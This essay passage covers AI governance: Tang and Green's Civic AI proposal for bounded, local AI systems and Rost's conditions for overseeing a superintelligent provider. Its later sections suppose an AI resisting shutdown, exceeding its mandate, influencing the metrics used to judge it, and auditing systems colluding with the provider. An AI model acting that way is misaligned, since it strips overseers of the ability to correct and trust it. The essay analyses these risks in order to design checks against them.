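Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have developed Civic AI, a proposal that would provide some of these checks. Its six principles appear in the institute's *Civic AI*. Four follow Tronto's phases of care, so an AI system should notice needs, take responsibility for them, meet them competently and respond to what recipients say. The fifth, solidarity, is about building trust across a whole community. The sixth, symbiosis, means that AI should belong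 to the communities it serves and have a sense of what is enough.

One motive for the proposal is Green's fear of "care-washing", in which companies use the language of care to disguise products that serve themselves. She observes that AI companies have begun to use this language. Anthropic, for example, wrote in a January 2026 document that it wants its model Claude to attend to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. Green wants minimum standards that people can hold companies to. A republican would want such standards even if the companies meant what they said.

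In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk given at Google DeepMind, Tang proposes that each AI system serve a particular place or community, like a kami, a spirit in the Japanese Shinto tradition that looks after one river or one old tree and has no ambition to manage the forest. Tang rejects the idea of AI as a gardener who tends humanity from above. Because a machine would not be modest by nature, people would have to impose limits on it. Tang suggests caps on its resources, a date on which it stops, agreements not to expand, and a fresh democratic decision before it takes on anything new. People could also appeal against its actions and write the tests that others use to judge it.

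This would meet several of the conditions for accountability. People could contest decisions and get rid of a system by letting it expire, and having many local systems would make them less dependent on any one. Tang says less about what rights individuals could claim, or who would enforce the limits if a company ignored them, but does say that changes in law and markets must follow the experiments.

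Tang's evidence comes mostly from Taiwan. When fraudsters flooded social media with fake videos of celebrities promoting investments, the government texted 200,000 people asking for suggestions on what to do. A representative group of 447 then discussed the problem at 44 virtual tables, while AI systems transcribed and summarised what they said. Their final proposals won more than 85% support, and the law changed within months. Social media companies now have to check who is paying for an advertisement.

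This is an example of citizens imposing rules on powerful companies, but they had a government that wanted their advice and could make the companies obey. They could also recognise a fraudulent advertisement and say what was wrong with it. Their success is weaker evidence that a town could set limits on a system whose work it couldn't follow.

Tang also argues for involving people even when a machine would decide better. If AI makes all our decisions, Tang says, "our civic muscle atrophies", as if we sent robots to the gym to exercise for us. This is the earlier complaint about lost ability, applied to self-government. Losing this ability matters more than forgetting how to bake, because people who can no longer make public decisions also can't supervise the provider.

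Several readers of the talk doubted that modest systems would survive. One argued that systems that seek power tend to gain more of it, so a single unlimited system would have a large advantage over its neighbours. Local systems might also agree to merge, and people would have too little to offer to be included. Tang replied that society should develop in ways that make defence easier than attack, so that cooperation becomes the better strategy. That would solve the problem, but Tang doesn't show that it can be done. Another reader thought that very large systems might take so many resources to update that many specialised ones would do better, in which case limits would be easier to maintain.

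Another reader worried that profit could lead a company that sells tax software to use AI to lobby for complicated tax forms. Tang's answer to this is more convincing. Governments could offer a simple public alternative, make it easy to switch companies, and buy only from suppliers with a duty to serve the public. None of these measures requires outwitting a superintelligence, and some governments already use them.

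### Checking a provider that knows more

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always taken for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. To see what happens without that assumption, he imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so the checks face an easier test than they would with a hostile machine.

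He sets six conditions that any such authority should meet and compares it with institutions where experts already hold power over people who know less.

| Condition | Existing comparison | Difficulty with a superintelligence | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate authority | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Citizens may be unable to follow its reasons | New political theory |
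| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its performance | Technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | It might be able to resist | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | European Commission | Less capable people can't control it | New political theory |
| Limited scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Each success is a reason to give it more to do | Better institutions |
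| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost concludes that the arrangement itself prevents the last three conditions and the demand for legitimacy from being met, so better engineering alone wouldn't be enough. He distinguishes between secret reasoning and reasoning that no human could follow. The makers of the Wisconsin software kept its workings secret, but a court could in principle have understood them. If a superintelligence is useful because it can think in ways that people can't, publishing its reasoning might not help them.

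His most important point is that the checks would weaken together. A central bank may be secretive about how it sets interest rates, but legislators can make up for that by questioning its governor and replacing her when her term ends. All these checks work because legislators can see whether inflation is on target and can hire economists to explain why it isn't. If overseers can't tell whether the provider is doing well, they learn little from its explanations, don't know what to ask, and have no good grounds for dismissing it.

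Limits on the system's role would also be hard to maintain. A government that sees the system succeed at one task has a sensible reason to give it another. In an emergency the system might exceed its mandate, and people grateful for the result would approve it afterwards. No single decision would look like a surrender of power. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up his office after sixteen days in 458 BC, once the crisis was over, but he lived among people whose opinion he had reason to care about.

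Rost's conditions might guarantee his result, since they come from theories that value public reasons and popular control. He replies that they don't condemn everything. Central banks, for example, largely meet the accountability condition. This answers the objection only in part, because none of his comparisons involves a radically superior mind, and their mixed results therefore can't show that his conditions would ever allow one to govern. But the point about checks weakening together doesn't depend on those theories, since anyone who wants to supervise a provider, for whatever reason, has to be able to tell good work from bad.

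People can do that for some goods without understanding how the provider works. They can notice that dinner hasn't arrived. An inspector can weigh loaves from a superintelligent baker as easily as from any other, and compare what two districts receive. It would be much harder to check a claim that the food will prevent disease in thirty years, or that the economy requires one district to have less this winter. Rost similarly suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes. He warns that it might influence the measures they use, but a count of missed meals would be harder to influence than an index of public health.

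A check can work even on a party that knows more than the people checking it. Judges can fine banks whose traders know far more about finance than they do, because the bailiffs obey the judge. The danger is greatest when the more capable party also controls the means of enforcement. This is a reason not to let whoever supplies food also supply the police, the courts or the auditors. This separation helps most against a human controller. The police can arrest the director, however intelligent her systems are, as long as she doesn't control the police. It helps less against Sparrow's machine, which might find a way around it.

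Overseers could use their own AI systems. Rost thinks several systems that check one another might reduce both domination and the danger of relying on a single one. People wouldn't need to match the provider's abilities if an independent system could explain the provider's mistakes to them. But they would need some assurance that the systems were independent, because three auditing systems built on the same model might all miss the same fraud. People also might not find out if the auditing systems began to cooperate with the provider.

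People would be safest if they could live for a while without help from anyone more capable, for example on food they had stored or could grow themselves. Spare farms and warehouses cost money every year and look wasteful while the provider is reliable. But a town with a year's food could refuse an unacceptable demand and spend the year looking for another supplier, while it would probably have to agree if it had only enough for three days.
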